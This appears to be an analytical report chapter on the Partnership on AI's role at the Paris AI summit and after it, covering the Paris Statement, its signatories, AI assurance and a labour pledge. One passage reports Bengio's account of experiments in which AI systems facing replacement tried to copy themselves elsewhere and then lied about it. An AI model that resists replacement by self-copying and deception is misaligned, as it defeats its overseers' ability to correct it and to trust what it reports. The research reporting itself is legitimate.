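PAI has already published one review of companies' behaviour, its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which builds on its 2023 guidance. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya examined what 13 developers had made public about the effects of their models after release. They drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

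The leading companies had made significant progress in sharing how people use their models and moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest had made only limited progress in that reporting. Developers reported cases of child sexual abuse material, but the public still did not know how common other misuse was. Developers had not published research on the risks of worker abuse in their supply chains, although PAI's baseline in 2023 included fair treatment of data workers. PAI relies on companies for much of its funding, so these fairly unflattering findings are some evidence that its funders did not dictate the result.

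Outside reviewers were more critical. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that foundation model transparency fell in 2025 after improving the year before. This doesn't necessarily contradict PAI, which looked at four post-release practices and graded the leaders separately. *Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Academics and non-profits covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly.

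All of this evidence is about disclosure. It is relevant to the third Seoul outcome and much of PAI's checklist, but it cannot establish whether any company has developed or released a model above its own threshold.

It does help with the question Finlay left open at Bletchley, of when a promise should become a legal duty. Outside researchers can test a finished model for bias, but only the developer can say with authority where its data came from or what labour went into moderating content. People interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* said that such disclosures often got low priority unless they helped sell a product or a regulation required them. An account of what a company pays its data workers probably won't win customers the way a good safety test might, so PAI's labour guidelines are among those most likely to need a law to back them.

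## AI in the public interest: PAI's requests at Paris and the move away from safety

In the Seoul commitments, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. By the time the summit opened, its French hosts had made safety one subject among several. Finlay accepted the wider agenda and asked governments to advance AI "in the public interest". PAI attached four requests to this loose phrase.

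### The French agenda and the Steering Committee

The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. At Bletchley, three of the four roundtables on risk had dealt with the dangers of frontier models. In Paris those dangers came under "trust", and leaders also discussed subjects new to the summits, such as AI's energy use.

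In her post after the summit, Finlay wrote that France had moved away from the safety focus of the British and Korean meetings and promoted open innovation, sustainability and international inclusion instead. She didn't object to the change, and she credited "widening the aperture" with a week of side events that drew thousands of people.

Her account leaves out some of the safety work that continued in Paris. According to the Australian Government, officials working on the trust theme also dealt with the network of AI safety institutes, Bengio's scientific report and the Seoul commitments. However, safety was no longer what the leaders had come to discuss.

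The foreign ministry described the Steering Committee as bringing together some 30 countries and international institutions. That description omits at least one member, since PAI is neither a country nor an international institution. Finlay wrote that the organisers took advice on the five themes through working groups and open calls for ideas. More than 800 participants from government, business, research and campaign groups joined working groups from the summer of 2024. The Australian Government went further, writing that the committee and working groups "led the summit outcomes". Finlay did not claim any part in drafting the final text. Her seat on the committee gave her an early chance to put PAI's case, but it does not show that she shaped the result.

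### Four requests and the text that followed

Shortly before the summit, Finlay's *True Innovation Requires Responsibility* (Partnership on AI, 2025) listed four things that PAI hoped to see in the leaders' declaration. Her post after the summit listed four requests that PAI had made to governments at each event it attended. The lists differ slightly, but both mention AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system does what its makers claim, for example through audits, evaluations, standards, disclosures and certification.

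| | Before the summit | After the summit | Paris Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Multistakeholder action and citizen participation | Multistakeholder engagement and citizen participation | Recognises a need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues"; nothing on citizens taking part |
| Research | Investment in open research, innovation and accountability measures | Investment in open research and innovation | A new platform to support open resources, audits and computing power; no sums of money |
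| Work | Support for workers and skills across the AI value chain | Support for workers and skills | A network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs; a wish to use AI to improve skills and working conditions |
| Governance | A clear plan for global governance, with accountability and interoperability, including through an assurance ecosystem | Work between governments on the interoperability of national assurance ecosystems | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel; alignment of existing efforts; nothing on assurance |

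The second list is shorter and easier to satisfy. "Accountability" appears twice in the first list and not at all in the second, which also replaces the plan for global governance with cooperation on assurance. PAI had probably not changed its mind, because Finlay still wrote about accountability elsewhere in the later post. But the choice of list affects how fully the Paris Statement meets PAI's requests.

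Finlay judged that the Statement, "while high level", had addressed most of PAI's topics. That is about right for her second list. The Statement covers open research and work. It covers participation only in part, because governments endorsed dialogue with organisations but did not mention a role for ordinary citizens. It does not cover assurance, although it includes "audit" among the things the new platform would support.

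The Statement does worse against the first list. It contains no plan for global governance and nothing on the people further down the value chain who prepare data for AI systems. On jobs, governments mainly agreed to learn more. "Addressed" is a fair word for this if it means "touched on", but they committed to very little.

### Who signed

Finlay wrote that 60 governments had signed. News reports gave several other figures, and the official lists changed too.

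The first English version from the Élysée, the French president's office, has 73 numbered signatories. Estonia appears twice, so the total is 72, made up of 57 countries and 15 organisations. AI Action Summit lists the UN, the OECD, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the AI company Hugging Face and the Partnership on AI (numbered 72) among the organisations.

The French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has a different list under the heading "signatory countries". It adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries, and keeps only two organisations, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names. The French hosts may have decided to count only governments, but they gave no reason on the list.

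Late signatures could explain the higher figures. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the Élysée thought more countries might sign in the hours after the event. AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025) gives 61 countries. Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations* counts the same 61 plus the two unions, for a total of 63, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The safest count is the 58 countries and two unions in the official French and Canadian copies, which matches Finlay's total of 60.

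Finlay did not mention in her post that PAI had been on the first list. If PAI did endorse the text, she was judging a document her own organisation had signed. The first list also included civil society alongside governments, which the Bletchley testing agreement had not done, but this didn't last.

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Vice President JD Vance had warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, as DW (2025) reported, but the US gave no immediate reason for refusing. A spokesperson for British Prime Minister Keir Starmer said that discussions were continuing and that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest.

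Finlay noted both absences but still called the result a "positive and inclusive signal". The absences were a serious problem for PAI's fourth request, because interoperability is worth much less without the country where Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are based.

### Why PAI thinks assurance helps innovation

PAI made its main case for assurance on 6 February, four days before the summit opened. The programme, Partnership on AI's *Developing an AI Assurance and Accountability Ecosystem* (2025), lists Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, as keynote speaker. Speakers from IBM, the Singapore government and two non-profits were to discuss what an assurance system needs. A second panel, with Mozilla, Hugging Face and the Ada Lovelace Institute, was about auditing open models, which is difficult because users can download and retrain a model after the audit, and the findings may not hold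 for the altered copy.

Finlay called assurance "crucial in unlocking innovation across sectors". She had said at Bletchley that regulation and innovation need not conflict, and she could now explain more specifically how assurance might serve both. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads X-rays. Without assurance, it has to trust the seller or run its own tests, and a cautious hospital may buy nothing instead. If an independent tester has already checked the software against an accepted standard, the hospital can buy with more confidence. If other countries accept the same standard, the seller doesn't have to repeat the process in each one.

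This is plausible, but if assurance were so good for business, companies ought to be paying for it already. Yet in a February 2026 post, *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India’s AI Impact Summit*, PAI reported too little market demand for independent assurance and too little incentive for companies to let outsiders examine their systems. Perhaps companies have not yet noticed the benefit, or perhaps much of it goes to the public while the company bears the cost and the risk of a bad result. In the second case, assurance will stay scarce until governments require it or pay for it.

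Finlay raised a different difficulty on the second day of the summit, at a panel that a French think tank organised with Microsoft and others. According to Renaissance Numérique's *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (2025), she said that companies such as Microsoft were committed to responsible development but lacked "a good scientific understanding" of what that might mean. She wanted international scientific institutions with clear ways of reaching consensus, and recalled the Asilomar conference fifty years earlier, where scientists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, added that the companies well established in third-party AI testing could be counted on one hand, or maybe two.

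Together, these remarks suggest that assurance will take a long time to develop. Auditors can already check whether a company published what it promised, but they cannot certify that a frontier model is safe until scientists agree on how to test for safety. PAI's plan for Paris therefore depended on the research that governments had begun to organise at Bletchley.

### Current AI and the pledge on work

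Finlay picked out two results from outside the Statement. The first was Current AI, a foundation that started with $400 million to pay for AI as a public good. It planned to support open datasets, smaller and less wasteful models, and work on accountability. Finlay thought coordinated work on these subjects would be crucial. Current AI appears to be the Statement's "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", whose founding members were Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. For PAI, it partly made up for the Statement's shortcomings, because it had funding and a purpose close to the "accountability measures" of the first list.

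The second was a pledge signed by over 70 employers, according to UNI Global Union's *Trustworthy AI pledge shows employer support for collective bargaining* (2025). Under the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025), companies promise to consult workers' representatives before they introduce AI, to invest in training, and to protect workers from discrimination and the misuse of surveillance. They also promise to require AI suppliers to respect global labour standards, including living wages, for everyone in the data supply chain, notably the workers who label and prepare data ("data enrichment").

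Finlay was pleased by the clause on data workers and wrote that PAI's guidelines had informed the pledge. The pledge does not name PAI, though its opening paragraphs cite the OECD, the G7, the International Labour Organisation and other bodies. Her claim is still believable, because PAI had put a living wage for data workers in its checklist for developers in 2023, and its event on 6 February included a labour session with speakers from UNI Global Union and the OECD. Unions had their own reasons to ask for the same thing, so PAI was probably one influence among several.

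The pledge's provisions for checking compliance are weak. A working group was to propose indicators by September 2025, and companies could then assess themselves and combine the results for the 2026 G7 summit in France. Finlay was promoting independent assurance that week but did not remark on how it differed from this self-assessment.

Finlay did find some common ground with the US government, writing that Vance had also spoken of a central role for American workers in deciding how AI is used.

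### The complaint about severe risks

Others were much less happy with the Paris summit. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes "extreme disappointment" among civil-society organisations that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, urged countries not to sign. PAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists the institute as a partner, so the disagreement extended to PAI's own members.

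A draft of the Statement had leaked before the summit. In Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI objected that the draft contained "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent systems, although heads of AI companies admitted that such systems could end all life on Earth. In the final Statement, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although many of them had warned of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

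The division of labour is also an argument against a broad summit agenda. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, points out that the UN, the OECD, the G20 and others were already working on AI's wider social effects when Bletchley took up extreme risks. A summit that turns to those wider effects leaves a subject that fewer institutions were covering. The British hosts used the same argument to defend Bletchley's narrow agenda. It has some force, because few other meetings could bring together the heads of government and the companies that build frontier models.

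Bouverot had said that it was "more than time that we move from science fiction". But at the panel where Finlay spoke, Bengio described recent experiments in which AI systems read that a new version would replace them, tried to copy themselves elsewhere, and then lied about it. Although these were experiments and not accidents, a government could ask a safety institute to examine the results. Bengio thought companies were investing too little in safety because they were busy competing, and that they lacked incentives such as legal liability.

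Finlay did not answer these critics in her post. On the panel she said that responsibility and safety would unlock innovation, which answers people who wanted deregulation but not people who wanted severe risks back on the agenda. Her call for scientific institutions comes closer to answering the second group, since such institutions would help with severe risks as well as others. She discussed the summit again on 27 February in London Futurists' *PAI at Paris* (2025). The hosts' episode notes link to Bouverot's remark and Bengio's report, so the dispute probably came up.

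At Bletchley, Finlay had warned against choosing between current and future harms. The Paris Statement came close to choosing current concerns over future ones. She could have criticised it by her own standard, but as a member of the Steering Committee she was perhaps not well placed to do so.

### From Paris to Delhi and Geneva

PAI spent the following year on assurance. The next summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). On the last day, Finlay presented two papers that she said had grown out of the Paris summit.

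The main paper, Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, divides assurance into three parts: standards to test against, methods of testing, and people with the skills to do it. Its 12 recommendations to policymakers include improving outside testers' access to AI systems, finding ways to show which testers deserve trust, and supporting safety institutes in assessing frontier models. The last of these brought some of the Bletchley agenda back into PAI's programme. None of the 12 would make outside audits compulsory, a notable gap given PAI's finding that few companies want to buy them.

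PAI produced the report with Resaro, an AI testing company that had joined PAI in October 2025, according to Resaro's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*. Resaro knows the subject, but it also stands to gain if governments spend more on assurance. A later report in the series, which the partners presented in Singapore in May 2026, has case studies from public administration, public safety and legal services. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes how the tests found specific faults to fix before the systems were ready for use. This is useful evidence that testing helps buyers, but it doesn't establish whether testing speeds up innovation.

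The second paper, Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, is about developing countries. Testing is expensive. Stephanie Ifayemi of PAI gave the example of HELM, Stanford's broad set of tests for language models, which took 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Testing in several languages adds to the work, since a model that is safe in English may behave differently in one of India's 120 or so languages.

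Vukosi Marivate, a South African computer scientist on PAI's board, has raised a criticism that complicates PAI's earlier request for interoperability. According to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI* (2026), he criticised the idea that a company could test once and then comply everywhere, because such a test could miss local languages and needs. A single test is cheap for the seller, but countries that had no part in designing it may learn little from the result. PAI proposes combining international standards with local methods, which is sensible but gives up some of the savings that made interoperability attractive.

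Finlay was pleased with two new commitments on frontier AI from Delhi, one to share data on how people use AI and the other to improve testing across languages. PAI had already asked frontier companies for usage data in 2025, but the timing alone doesn't show that its request led to the data-sharing commitment.

PAI was less satisfied with how the summits made decisions. In its post during the Delhi week, it wrote that civil society needed a seat "at the table where official outcomes" take shape, not only on panels. Finlay had been gentler after Bletchley, when she remarked on who was missing from the room.

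The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. PAI promised to hold regular calls with its network from spring 2026 so it could send the Swiss hosts practical recommendations. It made this promise in the post of 27 February 2026 that announced its tracking of summit commitments. PAI did not mention having a formal role like Finlay's in Paris in preparing the summit.
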